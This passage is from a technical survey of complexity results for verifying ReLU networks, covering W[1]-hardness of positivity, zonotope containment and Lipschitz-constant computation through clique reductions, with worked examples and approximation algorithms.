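2. For two colours r and l, the sum x_r + x_l therefore lies within 1/4 of the sum of the labels of v_r and v_l.
3. Since s_rl(x_r, x_l) is positive, x_r + x_l also lies within 1/4 of the label sum of some edge between these colours. The two label sums are integers that differ by less than 1/2, so they are equal. In a Sidon set, equal sums come from the same pair, so the edge joins v_r and v_l.

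Step 3 holds for every pair of colours, so v₁, …, v_k form a coloured clique. The maximum of f is therefore T if the graph has such a clique and at most T − 1 otherwise.

An input far from every label makes its node term zero, which keeps the output at or below T − 1. The inputs therefore don't have to be restricted to a box, unlike those of Sälzer and Lange's one-output network.

### A graph with six nodes

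Let k = 3, with the labels 1 and 2 for the red nodes, 4 and 8 for the green nodes, and 13 and 21 for the blue nodes. The possible label sums are:

| Colours | Label sums |
|---|---|
| Red and green | 5, 6, 9, 10 |
| Red and blue | 14, 15, 22, 23 |
| Green and blue | 17, 21, 25, 29 |

Suppose the only edges join 1 to 4, 1 to 13 and 4 to 13. The edge spikes are then at 5, 14 and 17, and the network has 3·(6 + 3) = 27 hidden neurons. At the input (1, 4, 13) all three node terms and all three edge terms are 1, so the output is 6.

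Without the edge between 4 and 13, the spike at 17 is missing and the output at (1, 4, 13) drops to 5. No other input gives a higher output, because the graph no longer contains a triangle.

Inputs near a clique also reveal it. With all three edges present, the output at (1.05, 4, 13) is 5.2. The red node term falls to 0.6 and the two edge terms that involve x₁ fall to 0.8 each, but the total is still above 5, which is impossible without a triangle.

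The node spikes are essential, as a different graph on the same nodes shows. Its only edges join 1 to 4, 2 to 13 and 8 to 21, and no two of them share a node. Yet at the input (−4.5, 9.5, 19.5) the three pairwise sums are 5, 15 and 29, so all three edge terms reach 1. There are always three numbers with any given pairwise sums, but they need not correspond to nodes. Here all three node terms are zero, so the output is only 3.

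### Removing the biases

Adding the output bias 1 − T to the network gives

g(x) = f(x) + 1 − T.

The maximum of g is 1 if the graph has a coloured clique and at most 0 otherwise. Since d = k, positivity is therefore W[1]-hard in d for networks with biases. In the six-node example, the bias is −5, and the output at (1, 4, 13) is 1 for the triangle and 0 when an edge is missing.

For surjectivity and zonotopes, the proof must also work without biases. The output of g always lies between 1 − T and 1, so g is not surjective for any graph. Setting the biases to zero makes the three neurons of every spike cancel, so the network computes the zero function.

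Froese and colleagues instead use a standard algebraic trick called homogenisation. They add an input y and multiply every bias by it. If g(x) = Σ c_i·max(0, a_i·x + b_i) + B, the new network computes

H(x, y) = Σ c_i·max(0, a_i·x + b_i·y) + B·|y|.

The biases have become weights on the new input, and two extra neurons compute |y|. The network now has k + 1 inputs and no biases, and H(x, 1) = g(x).

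H is positively homogeneous, so for y > 0 it satisfies H(x, y) = y·g(x/y), which has the same sign as g(x/y). For y = 0 the spikes cancel and the output is 0.

Negative values of y need more care, because the homogenised network can be positive there even if the original network is never positive. For example, max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x) is never positive, but its homogenisation, max(0, x − y) − max(0, x), equals 1 at x = 0, y = −1.

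Froese and colleagues proved a lemma that shows exactly when this problem does not arise. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z and |1| = |−1|,

H(x, 1) − H(−x, −1) = Σ c_i·(a_i·x + b_i).

The right-hand side is what the hidden neurons would contribute if they never applied the maximum. For the harmful example it is (x − 1) − x = −1. For a spike it is zero. With z = x_c − ω_v, for instance, a node spike gives

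8(z + 1/8) − 16z + 8(z − 1/8) = 0,

and the edge spikes cancel in the same way. So H(−x, −1) = H(x, 1) for every x, and the half of the input space with y < 0 is a mirror image of the half with y > 0.

It follows that H has a positive output exactly when g does. If g(x) > 0, then H(x, 1) > 0. Conversely, suppose H(x, y) > 0. Then y is not zero. If y is positive, g is positive at x/y. If y is negative, dividing by |y| and using the mirror symmetry shows that g is positive at −x/|y|, which equals x/y.

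In the triangle example, H(1, 4, 13, 1) = 1. Doubling all four inputs doubles the output to 2, and changing all their signs instead leaves it at 1.

Positivity is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to d even without biases. The description length N of the network is polynomial in |V|, and d = k + 1. An algorithm that decides positivity in ρ(d)·N^o(d) time would solve Multicoloured Clique in ρ(k + 1)·|V|^o(k) time, which the ETH rules out. The reduction also runs in polynomial time, so it gives another proof that positivity is NP-hard.

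The same lower bound holds for verification with arbitrary polyhedra P and Q, which includes the complement of positivity as a special case.

### Surjectivity and zonotopes

The same reduction works for surjectivity. All labels are at least 1, so every spike is zero when x = 0, and H(0, 1) = 1 − T, which is negative for k ≥ 2. Since H has no biases and always takes a negative value somewhere, it is surjective exactly when it also takes a positive value. Surjectivity is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to d and has the same lower bound under the ETH. Froese and colleagues asked in 2024 whether it was fixed-parameter tractable.

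Zonotope non-containment is the geometric form of positivity for bias-free networks, so it is also W[1]-hard and has the same lower bound. In this reduction, a node spike with label ω has two neurons with positive output weights. Their weight vectors u and v both have 8 on their colour's input, and have 1 − 8ω and −1 − 8ω respectively on y. The neuron with the negative output weight has weight vector u + v. The spike therefore contributes a parallelogram with sides u and v to the zonotope Z⁺, but only the diagonal u + v to Z⁻. Edge spikes work the same way.

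The only non-zero entry of u − v is a 2 in the y-direction, so the parallelogram extends at most one unit above and below its diagonal in that direction. The output bias adds to Z⁻ a segment in the y-direction from −(T − 1) to T − 1. This segment is too short to make up for the thickness that all the diagonals lack if and only if the graph has a coloured clique. In the triangle example, Z⁺ has 18 generators and Z⁻ has 11, in four dimensions.

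So control engineers can't expect a general containment test to run in polynomial time with an exponent independent of the dimension d. Checking every corner of an inner zonotope with n generators takes n^(d−1)·poly(N) time, and under the ETH, the exponent for any general test has to grow linearly with d.

Kulmburg and Althoff showed that zonotope containment is equivalent to maximising the norm defined by one zonotope over another, so this maximisation problem is also W[1]-hard. The result does not settle the complexity of maximising the L_p-norms in the COLT question, because those norms are fixed in advance.

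### Approximating the maximum

Froese and colleagues also proved that approximating the maximum of a 2-layer network over a polyhedron within any multiplicative factor is W[1]-hard with respect to d, and that no algorithm can do it in ρ(d)·N^o(d) time if the ETH holds. The 2024 paper had shown only NP-hardness.

The proof uses g on the box in which every input lies between 0 and |V|³. This box contains all the labels, so the maximum of g over it is 1 if the graph has a coloured clique and at most 0 otherwise.

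The homogenised network gives a slightly cleaner version, since its maximum over a box around the origin is never negative. Let M be the largest label, and restrict x₁, …, x_k to the range from −M to M and y to the range from −1 to 1. The maximum of H on this box is 1 if there is a coloured clique, and otherwise 0, attained at the origin. As in the 2024 proof, the sign of the approximation then determines whether a coloured clique exists.

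The guarantee fails because the output bias moves the no-case down to zero. Before that shift, the maximum was either T or at most T − 1, which are close together. The construction therefore gives a weaker result for additive errors. An algorithm that estimates the maximum of g with an error below 1/2 would still find the clique, but the outputs of g on the box can span an interval of length up to T. For k = 10, T is 55, so the construction rules out only errors below about 0.9 per cent of T.

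### Verification in a small ball

The 2024 paper showed that a hardness result for bias-free networks can be carried over to any small ball around an input by shifting the network. Since H has no biases, robustness checks on small balls are also hard with respect to the input dimension. This last claim is inferred from the two proofs, not quoted as a theorem.

Choose a centre z in d = k + 1 dimensions, a radius r and a threshold t, all rational, and let

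G(x) = H(x − z) + t.

By the 2024 argument, G exceeds t somewhere in the ball exactly when H is positive somewhere. Deciding whether a 2-layer network exceeds a threshold on a ball is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to d, and, assuming the ETH, no algorithm can do it in ρ(d)·N^o(d) time. Both results hold for balls in every L_p-norm with p ≥ 1, however small the radius.

The hard instances can also leave a narrow margin at the centre. The labels of a clique, together with y = 1, form an input whose largest entry is at most M. Scaling this input by r/M puts it in the L_∞-ball of radius r (with the centre moved to the origin) and gives an output of r/M. Lowering the output bias of G by r/(2M) puts the centre below the threshold by that amount. The maximum on the ball is then t − r/(2M) without a clique and at least t + r/(2M) with one.

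M can be as large as |V|³. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and a radius r = 0.1, the formula may guarantee a margin of only 5 × 10^(−11). The same calculation for Positive Cut gave a far larger margin, r/2, but that network has one input per node.

### What "essentially optimal" means

For 2-layer networks, enumeration takes n^d·poly(N) time, where N is the instance size. Froese and colleagues call such methods "essentially optimal" because, under the ETH, no algorithm runs in ρ(d)·N^o(d) time for any function ρ. The exponent of N must therefore grow at least linearly with d.

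The table compares four running times for n = 1,000 neurons and d = 16 inputs, leaving out factors polynomial in N.

| Running time | Steps for n = 1,000 and d = 16 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| n^d | 10^48 | enumeration achieves it |
| n^(d/2) | 10^24 | open |
| n^√d | 10^12 | impossible under the ETH |
| 2^(d²) · n | 1.2 × 10^80 | impossible under the ETH |

The last row shows that the theorem is about how running time grows. At this size, an algorithm taking 2^(d²)·n steps would be far slower than enumeration. But it would be faster for large enough n, because its running time grows only linearly with n, and the ETH rules out such growth.

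A constant factor in the exponent can matter greatly in practice. With 1,000 neurons and 10 inputs, at a billion steps per second, n^(d/2) steps would take less than two weeks, while n^d steps would take about 30 trillion years. The ETH bound does not rule out a running time of n^(cd) for any fixed c > 0, and Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can achieve this with c below 1.

Their reduction could not settle this question even under a much stronger assumption. Suppose that solving Multicoloured Clique took about |V|^k steps, roughly the time needed to try every combination of nodes. A graph may have around |V|² edges, and the network has three hidden neurons per edge, so n can also be around |V|². An algorithm that decides positivity in n^(cd) steps would then solve the clique problem in about |V|^(2ck) steps, which contradicts the assumption only if c is below 1/2. Ruling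 out n^(0.9d) steps, for example, would require a more compact network or a different source problem.

The theorem also describes only how the exponent must grow as d increases, so it gives no lower bound for any single value of d. It would still hold if some algorithm were fast for every network with up to 20 inputs and slow for larger ones. For a controller with five inputs, enumeration takes polynomial time, and W[1]-hardness does not show how far a better method could reduce the exponent.

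### Small and sparse weights

The hard networks use only ordinary weights. After homogenisation, each edge neuron has non-zero weights on only three inputs (two colours and y), and each node neuron on only two. The weights on the colour inputs are 4, 8 or 16. The weights on y are larger because they contain the labels, but still polynomial in the number of nodes. In the triangle example, no weight exceeds 336 in absolute value.

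Froese and colleagues conclude that, even with one hidden layer, these problems remain hard when the weights are small and sparse. The lower bound also applies to algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the weights, not just in their number of digits.

The "small" weights here may still grow with the network. If each hidden weight and bias can take only q different values, as with 8-bit numbers, then positivity of 2-layer networks is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d, for fixed q. Such a network has at most q^(d+1) different hidden neurons. This bound depends only on q and d, so a program can merge identical neurons by adding their output weights, and then try every activation pattern of the remaining neurons. The algorithm is impractical, since 8-bit weights and three inputs already allow 2^32 different neurons. But it shows that the labels in the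 reduction cannot all come from a fixed finite set, unless FPT equals W[1].

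## 2025 and 2026: Lipschitz constants, exact and approximate

The clique gadgets that make positivity hard to decide with few inputs also make the Lipschitz constant hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux had proved NP-hardness only for the L_2-constant. Froese and colleagues extended this to the L_p-constant for every p in (0, ∞] and proved that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d, even with one hidden layer.

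### Tilting the gadgets

Let f be the clique network with k inputs and T = k + C(k, 2) spikes, one for each colour and each pair of colours. A clique raises the output of f to T, but the Lipschitz constant depends on slopes, so a clique must also make the slopes add up. In f, the slopes add up only partly, because spikes for different colours rise in different directions. For example, when p = 1, the constant is the largest absolute value of any gradient entry. Only spikes that involve the first colour contribute to the entry for x₁, so it reaches its maximum whenever some node of that colour has a neighbour in every other colour, even if the graph has no clique.

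Froese and colleagues therefore add one input, y, which shifts all the others together:

h(x, y) = f(x₁ + Ty, …, x_k + Ty).

The rising side of a node spike has slope 8 in its own input, so it has slope 8T in y. An edge spike has slope 4 in each of its two inputs, which also gives 8T in y. Every spike now contributes 8T, 0 or −8T to the slope in the y-direction.

If the graph has a coloured clique, set y = 0 and set each x_c to 1/16 below the label of the clique's node of colour c. This point lies on the rising side of all T spikes, and the slope in the y-direction is 8T². A unit step along y has L_p-length 1 for every p, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T².

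If there is no clique, every input makes at least one spike zero, so at most T − 1 spikes contribute. The gradient of a node spike has entries of size 8 and 8T, and that of an edge spike has entries of size 4, 4 and 8T, so both gradients have dual norm at most 8(T + 1). The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 8(T + 1)(T − 1) = 8T² − 8.

For k = 3, T is 6 and the two values are 288 and 280. In the earlier six-node graph, whose edges join the nodes labelled 1, 4 and 13, the gradient of h just below these labels is (16, 16, 16, 288). Removing the edge between 4 and 13 changes the gradient to (16, 12, 12, 240). For p = ∞, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries, which is 280 for this second gradient, so the upper bound cannot be improved for this norm.

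The network h has k + 1 inputs, so under the ETH no algorithm computes the Lipschitz constant in ρ(d)·N^o(d) time for any p, which makes enumeration close to optimal here too.

The gap also limits approximation, although Froese and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The two values differ by one part in T², and T depends only on k. Suppose an algorithm could approximate the constant within a factor of 1 + ε in g(d, 1/ε)·poly(N) time, for some function g. With ε well below 1/T², it could decide in FPT time whether a clique exists. So general 2-layer networks have no such approximation scheme unless FPT equals W[1].

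### Three layers rule out every approximation factor

A crude estimate for one hidden layer is still easy to compute. Merging neurons that share a hyperplane and rewriting them with absolute values, as for surjectivity, puts the network, up to a constant, in the form

f(x) = a·x + Σ κ_i·|u_i·x + b_i|,

with m different hyperplanes. Every gradient is a sum of a and the vectors κ_i·u_i, each with a plus or minus sign. Crossing only the i-th hyperplane changes the gradient by 2κ_i·u_i, so the gradient on one of the two sides has at least the dual norm of κ_i·u_i. Far from the origin, opposite directions have opposite signs in every term. The two gradients there have the average a, so one of them has at least the dual norm of a. Let M be the largest dual norm among a and all the κ_i·u_i. The Lipschitz constant then lies between M and (m + 1)·M.

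A second hidden layer removes even this guarantee. Let g be the clique network with output bias 1 − T, so that its maximum is 1 if there is a coloured clique and at most 0 otherwise. Now pass its output through one more neuron:

max(0, g(x)).

Without a clique, this 3-layer network computes the zero function, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. With a clique, the output is 1 at the clique's labels and zero far away, so the constant is positive. An estimate that is correct within any factor, even one that grows exponentially with the network's size, must therefore be zero in the first case and positive in the second. For the six-node graph, the network's output is zero except for a bump of height 1 around (1, 4, 13), and removing any edge of the triangle removes the bump.

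Approximating the L_p-constant of a 3-layer network within any factor is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to d for every p in (0, ∞], and under the ETH it again cannot be done in ρ(d)·N^o(d) time. Jordan and Dimakis had ruled out approximation factors up to almost N for two norms, and the 2024 paper by Froese et al. had proved NP-hardness for every factor. The new result shows that the problem remains hard when parameterized by the number of inputs.

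### Convex networks and their polytopes

All these constructions need negative weights, because a spike has to come down again. In 2017, Amos and colleagues introduced input-convex networks, which cannot produce spikes. All weights after the first layer are nonnegative, so each later neuron adds convex functions with nonnegative weights and takes the maximum with zero. Both steps preserve convexity. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) mentions uses in optimal control and optimal transport. Finding the minimum of such a network takes polynomial time, whereas for general networks it is NP-hard.

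A convex network f also has the same Lipschitz constant as its bias-free version f₀. Along a straight line, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the steepest slopes continue arbitrarily far from the origin, where the biases no longer affect the gradient. For example, max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 1) has slopes −1, 0 and 1. Without biases it becomes |x|, which loses the flat part but keeps the two steepest slopes.

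The function f₀ is a maximum of finitely many linear functions a_i·x, which makes it the support function of a polytope P, the convex hull of the vectors a_i. For p ≥ 1 and the dual exponent q,

L_p(f) = max over y in P of ‖y‖_q = max over ‖x‖_p = 1 of f₀(x).

The first equality holds because norms are convex and so reach their maximum over P at a corner, where y is the gradient on some linear region. The second holds because the dual norm of y is the largest value of x·y over inputs x of norm 1, and the largest value of x·y over points y in P is f₀(x). So the constant is the largest output of the bias-free network on inputs of norm 1. This can fail for non-convex networks. For example, the function |x₁| − |x₂| is at most 1 on the unit circle, but its L_2-constant is √2.

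With one hidden layer, the output weights can be absorbed into the neurons, so f₀(x) = Σ max(0, w_i·x) and P is the zonotope generated by the weight vectors. Das and colleagues illustrate this with the weight vectors (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The zonotope is a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1), which are the gradients on the network's six regions. The corner (2, 2) has the largest q-norm for every q, so the Lipschitz constant is 2 for p = 1, 2√2 for p = 2 and 4 for p = ∞.

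Researchers in clustering and signal processing study the Longest Vector Sum problem, which is to choose some of the given vectors so that their sum is as long as possible.

### Linear programs for p = 1 and p = ∞

The polytope of a deeper convex network can have a huge number of corners and sides. But work by Hertrich and Loho from 2024 implies that it is the projection of a higher-dimensional polytope with a short description. Linear programming duality gives one such description for ReLU networks. Let W_k be the weight matrix of the k-th of m hidden layers and let w be the vector of output weights. Then P consists of all points y = W₁ᵀu₁ for which some vectors u₁, …, u_m satisfy

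0 ≤ u_m ≤ w and 0 ≤ u_k ≤ W_(k+1)ᵀ·u_(k+1) for every k < m.

These inequalities are a relaxed form of backpropagation, the standard method of computing a gradient from the output layer back to the input. In backpropagation, an active neuron passes on its whole signal and an inactive one passes on nothing, whereas here each neuron may pass on any fraction. With one hidden layer, only 0 ≤ u₁ ≤ w remains, which defines a zonotope.

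For p = 1, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of y. We can maximise it by maximising y_i and −y_i for each of the d coordinates, which takes 2d linear programs. For p = ∞, the dual norm is the L_1-norm, and maximising it takes 2^d linear programs, as it does for general polytopes. A convex network with ten inputs needs 20 programs for the L_1-constant and 1,024 for the L_∞-constant, however many layers it has.

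The L_1-constant of a convex network is therefore computable in polynomial time, and the L_∞-constant is fixed-parameter tractable in d. Baburin and Pyatkin proved the zonotope case in 2007, and Froese and colleagues extended it to any depth and to maxout networks, whose neurons output the larger of two affine functions. The exponential factor in the running time for p = ∞ is probably unavoidable, since Bodlaender and colleagues showed in 1990 that maximising the L_1-norm over a zonotope is NP-hard. For general networks, both problems are NP-hard and W[1]-hard.

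### Why the other norms stayed open

The cases q = 1 and q = ∞ are easy because the unit ball of the dual norm is a polytope, and the algorithm can solve one linear program per facet. For q = ∞ the ball is a cube with 2d facets, and for q = 1 it has 2^d facets. For every q strictly between 1 and ∞, the ball is not a polytope, so no finite set of linear programs computes the norm exactly. The best known exact algorithms for one hidden layer instead enumerate the vertices of the zonotope, which takes n^(d−1)·poly(N) time.

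Existing hardness proofs did not apply either. The proof for general 2-layer networks needs spikes. The proof by Knauer and colleagues describes its polytopes by inequalities, and writing a zonotope this way can take exponentially more space than listing its generators. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) also point out, in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, that a reduction has to force a choice of exactly one node from each group, but a vector sum can include or omit each generator independently. A simplex (a generalised triangle) with one corner per option would force the choice, but simplices with three or more corners are not zonotopes.

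### Corners on a circle

In August 2026, three papers independently proved that the problem is W[1]-hard. The table lists what each paper covers. In the table, k is the clique size or the number of nodes in the pattern graph.

| Paper | Norms maximised over the zonotope | Source problem | Dimension | Running time excluded under the ETH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | every rational p in (1, ∞) | Multicoloured Clique | 2k for p = 2, otherwise 4k | ρ(d)·N^o(d) |
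| Cao, Qi and Wang | every rational p in (1, ∞) | binary constraint satisfaction, then Multicoloured Clique | 2k + 1 | ρ(d)·N^o(d) |
| Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana | p = 2 | Partitioned Subgraph Isomorphism | 11k + 1 | ρ(d)·N^o(d/log d) |

The details given here about Cao, Qi and Wang's work come from Das and colleagues, who also report that a pipeline of AI agents found a proof for p = 2 with 2k + 1 dimensions. Das and colleagues also used language models, including for critical parts of their proofs.

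All these proofs place points on a circle. A centrally symmetric polygon is a zonotope generated by half of its sides. If its corners lie on a circle around the centre, no other point of the polygon is as far from the centre. A sum of maximum length must therefore end at a corner, and each corner can stand for one option.

Das and colleagues give each colour its own plane, which makes 2k dimensions in total. The a-th node of a colour corresponds to the point

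u_a = ((1 − a²)/(1 + a²), 2a/(1 + a²)),

which lies on the unit circle and has rational coordinates. For two nodes the points are (0, 1) and (−3/5, 4/5). Together with their negatives they form a rectangle, whose corners are the four sums ±g₁ ± g₂ with g₁ = (−0.3, −0.1) and g₂ = (0.3, −0.9).

For a zonotope centred at the origin, the largest Euclidean norm equals the largest value of the support function over all directions y of length 1. So the proof can look for the best direction instead of the longest vector. Let y_i be the part of y in the plane of colour i, and let h_i be the support function of that colour's polygon. The node term is

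F(y) = ω₁·h₁(y₁) + … + ω_k·h_k(y_k),

where the ω_i are positive rational numbers whose squares add up to 1. Each polygon lies in the unit disc, so h_i(y_i) is at most the length of y_i, and a non-zero y_i reaches this bound only by pointing at a corner. It follows that F is at most 1, and that F(y) = 1 only if y selects one node, or its negative, in every colour. At distance D from the nearest selecting direction, F is exactly 1 − D²/2.

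### Rewarding edges without spikes

The edge term must reward directions that select adjacent nodes. A general network could use spikes, but a centred zonotope's support function is a sum of absolute values |g·y|. Das and colleagues showed that such sums can still encode any graph, provided the rewards are small. Let s₁, …, s_M be vectors of equal length, no two of them parallel, and let b₁, …, b_M be any rational numbers. Then there are generators g_t and a number δ > 0 with

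Σ_t |g_t·s_m| = 1 + δ·b_m for every m.

To see why, consider all the lists of values that such sums can take at s₁, …, s_M. They form a convex cone, and the claim holds if the list (1, …, 1) lies in the interior of this cone, since we can then move a little in any direction. Suppose it does not. Then some non-zero vector c satisfies Σ c_m ≤ 0, but Σ c_m·|w·s_m| ≥ 0 for every w. Now average the second sum over all w of length 1. The terms |w·s_m| all have the same average because the s_m have the same length, so the average of the whole sum is at most zero. A continuous function that is never negative can have such an average only if it is zero everywhere. But each term with c_m ≠ 0 has a crease along the hyperplane w·s_m = 0, which no other term shares, so the sum cannot be zero everywhere. (Das and colleagues use a variant of Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities.)

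For each pair of colours, the vectors s_m represent all pairs of nodes, with b_m = 1 if the nodes are adjacent and 0 otherwise. The problem has only four dimensions, two for each colour, so a linear program of polynomial size finds the generators.

The reduction multiplies the edge terms by a small number η and adds them to F. If there is no clique, every selecting direction falls short of the clique value by at least ηδ, where δ is now the smallest reward for any pair of colours. Moving a distance D away from a selecting direction raises the edge terms by at most ηΛD, for some constant Λ, but lowers the node term by D²/2. The net gain is therefore at most η²Λ²/2, which for small enough η is less than ηδ/2 and cannot make up for a missing edge. The largest norm thus determines whether the graph has a coloured clique.

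### From the Euclidean norm to other norms

A short calculation extends the result to other values of p. Given a zonotope Z in d dimensions, Das and colleagues build one in 2d dimensions. Each generator a becomes (εa, −εa), and one new generator has every entry equal to 1. The longest vectors include the new generator and have the form (1 + εx, 1 − εx) for points x in Z, where 1 stands for the vector of ones. For each coordinate, with t = εx_i,

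(1 + t)^p + (1 − t)^p ≈ 2 + p(p − 1)·t².

Adding up the coordinates gives 2d + p(p − 1)·ε²·‖x‖₂², up to a much smaller error, so maximising the L_p-norm of the new vectors means maximising the Euclidean norm of x. For p = 3 the approximation is exact, and t = 0.1 gives 1.331 + 0.729 = 2.06. For p = 1, where the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, the factor p(p − 1) is zero and the construction fails.

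The exponent dual to a rational p in (1, ∞) is also a rational number in (1, ∞), so computing the L_p-Lipschitz constant of a convex 2-layer network is W[1]-hard for all these p, with the same lower bound under the ETH. Adding layers that pass the output on unchanged extends the result to deeper convex networks.

### A reduction with a wider gap

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana cover only the Euclidean norm and prove a slightly weaker bound for exact computation, but they prove more about approximation. They start from a problem with a small pattern graph of k nodes and a large host graph whose nodes are divided into k groups, one for each pattern node. The task is to choose one host node from each group so that whenever two pattern nodes are adjacent, the host nodes chosen for them are adjacent too. Multicoloured Clique is the special case where all pattern nodes are adjacent to each other.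 In the version used here, every pattern node has exactly three neighbours, so the pattern has only 3k/2 edges.

Each pattern node has a polygon that selects a host node, and each pattern edge has a polygon that selects a host edge. This takes 5k/2 planes. Another 3k planes, one for each end of each pattern edge, are used to check that the selected edge ends at the selected node. In each of these planes, the node and the edge each add a unit vector that encodes a host node. If the two vectors are equal, their sum has squared length 4, and otherwise it is shorter. One extra coordinate keeps all the polygons centred, for a total of 11k + 1 dimensions.

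If the pattern were a clique, the number of edge polygons would grow quadratically in k. The sparse pattern avoids this growth, but the known ETH bound for it has k/log k in the exponent, which explains the logarithm in the table. The resulting convex networks have integer weights, and each hidden neuron has non-zero weights on at most nine inputs.

Das and colleagues' main construction obtains δ from a linear program, which guarantees only that the gap between yes- and no-instances has polynomially many digits, so the gap can be exponentially small. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that the relative gap in their own construction is at least 1 divided by a polynomial in the instance size. An approximation with an error slightly smaller than this gap therefore solves the problem exactly, and 1/ε is still polynomial. So unless FPT equals W[1], no deterministic algorithm approximates the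 Lipschitz constant within a factor of 1 + ε in g(d)·poly(N, 1/ε) time.

### Approximation algorithms for convex networks

If the running time may grow faster with 1/ε, the Lipschitz constant of a convex network can be approximated well. A rough estimate of the L_2-constant takes only polynomial time. The Euclidean norm of a vector lies between its largest absolute entry and √d times that entry, so the 2d linear programs for the L_1-constant also determine the L_2-constant within a factor of √d, which is about 3.2 for ten inputs.

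A more precise method evaluates the bias-free network f₀ at many inputs of norm 1 and returns the largest output. Suppose the Lipschitz constant is L and f₀(x*) = L for some x* of norm 1. Because f₀ changes by at most L per unit of distance, its output is at least (1 − ε)·L at any test input within ε of x*. In any norm, (1 + 2/ε)^d test inputs are enough to ensure that every input of norm 1 is within ε of one of them.

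For the Euclidean norm, the test inputs can be further apart. Let y* be the gradient with norm L. At a test input x at distance r from x*, the output is still at least x·y* = (1 − r²/2)·L. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use this to get a deterministic algorithm that takes (1/ε)^O(d)·poly(N) time. For a network with two input variables, 23 evenly spaced directions are enough for an accuracy of 1 per cent, regardless of its number of neurons.

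The table compares three other algorithms for one hidden layer with n neurons. The last column shows how much computation an accuracy of ε = 0.01 requires when d = 5, leaving out factors that do not depend on ε.

| Algorithm | Guarantee | Running time | Cost of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Shenmaier, 2018) | factor 1 − ε with probability 1 − 1/e, any norm | (1 + 2/ε)^d·poly(d, n) | 3 × 10^11 |
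| Sparsification (Froese and colleagues) | factor 1 + ε with high probability, any norm | (c·d·log d/ε²)^(d−1), times the cost of computing one norm, plus poly(n) | 10^16 |
| Deterministic scheme (Cao, Qi and Wang) | factor 1 − ε always, L_p-norms | f_p(d)·ε^(−(d−1)/2)·poly(N, log(1/ε)) | 10^4 |

One run of Shenmaier's algorithm succeeds with a probability of about 63 per cent. If we repeat it ten times and keep the longest vector, the probability of failure drops to about 0.005 per cent.

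One can shrink the network by sparsification and then solve the problem exactly on the smaller network. The support function of a centred zonotope is a sum of n absolute values. An algorithm published by Cohen and Peng in 2015 replaces it with a weighted sum of O(d·log d/ε²) terms. With high probability, this sum is correct within a factor of 1 + ε for all inputs at once. A program can then enumerate the corners of the smaller zonotope, and the number of corners does not depend on n. Froese and colleagues note that this method has a longer worst-case running time than sampling but might be faster in practice.

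Their theorem needs a small correction. It claims that each zonotope lies inside a copy of the other slightly enlarged from the origin, even if the origin is a corner. This fails, for example, when the n generators are the edges of a cone in three dimensions, because any zonotope that satisfies the claim then needs a generator along each edge. The claim holds for centred zonotopes, and moving the smaller zonotope back to the original centre changes the largest norm only by a relative error proportional to ε, so the approximation algorithm still works with a different constant.

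*Linear-size ℓ₁ sparsifiers* (2026) removes the logarithm, proving that O(d/ε²) generators are enough. But its algorithm takes 2^n time up to a polynomial factor, which is long enough to try all 2^n sums and find the longest one exactly.

The scheme by Cao, Qi and Wang has the smallest exponent of 1/ε in the table, (d − 1)/2. According to Das and colleagues, the three also proved that no algorithm can reduce the dependence on the accuracy to (1/ε)^o(d) under the ETH, so this exponent is optimal up to a constant factor.

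None of these algorithms extends to general 3-layer networks. In a convex network, the inputs of norm 1 with nearly the largest output include a patch around x* whose size depends only on ε, so a fixed set of test inputs is enough to hit it. In max(0, g(x)), the bump extends less than 1/8 from the clique's labels in each coordinate, and the network is flat everywhere else. The labels can be as large as |V|³. A test set guaranteed to hit the bump must cover every combination of nodes that might form a clique, so its size grows like |V|^k when the groups are of similar size.

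## September 2026: each added layer raises the hardness in the input dimension

Further layers can pass on a 2-layer network's output unchanged, so positivity of deeper networks is at least W[1]-hard in the input dimension d. Froese and colleagues strengthened this bound in the version of their paper dated 3 September 2026, proving that positivity of ℓ-layer networks is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to d for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2. Each added layer therefore raises the lower bound by one level of the W-hierarchy.

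The higher levels matter if the conjectures about the lower ones are false. An FPT algorithm for Clique would remove the known evidence against an FPT algorithm for 2-layer positivity, but 3-layer positivity would still have no such algorithm unless FPT also equals W[2]. Adding layers does not change the running-time bound under the ETH, because the bound excludes ρ(d)·N^o(d) for every fixed ℓ, and the o(d) hides constant factors such as ℓ − 1.

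### Formulas with k true variables

For three or more layers, the reduction starts from Boolean formulas instead of cliques. A formula is t-normalised if it is an AND of ORs of ANDs and so on, with t levels, where the lowest level combines variables or negated variables. The 2-normalised formulas are ANDs of ORs, like those in 3-SAT but with clauses of any length. Weighted t-Normalised Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a t-normalised formula has a satisfying assignment with exactly k true variables. According to *Fixed-parameter complexity of semantics for logic programs*, Downey and Fellows proved that for every t ≥ 2 this problem is complete for W[t], meaning it is both W[t]-hard and in W[t].

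Consider the formula

F = (z₁ ∨ z₂) ∧ (z₂ ∨ z₃)

with k = 1. The only solution is to make z₂ true. This is an instance of Dominating Set on the path 1–2–3. The first clause requires a chosen node at or next to node 1, and the second requires the same for node 3. Node 2 needs no clause of its own, since any choice that satisfies the first clause also covers it.

A formula is monotone if it has no negations and antimonotone if every variable in it is negated. Froese and colleagues use monotone formulas for even t and antimonotone formulas for odd t. The problem remains W[t]-complete under these restrictions, as *What makes normalized weighted satisfiability tractable* (2011) notes.

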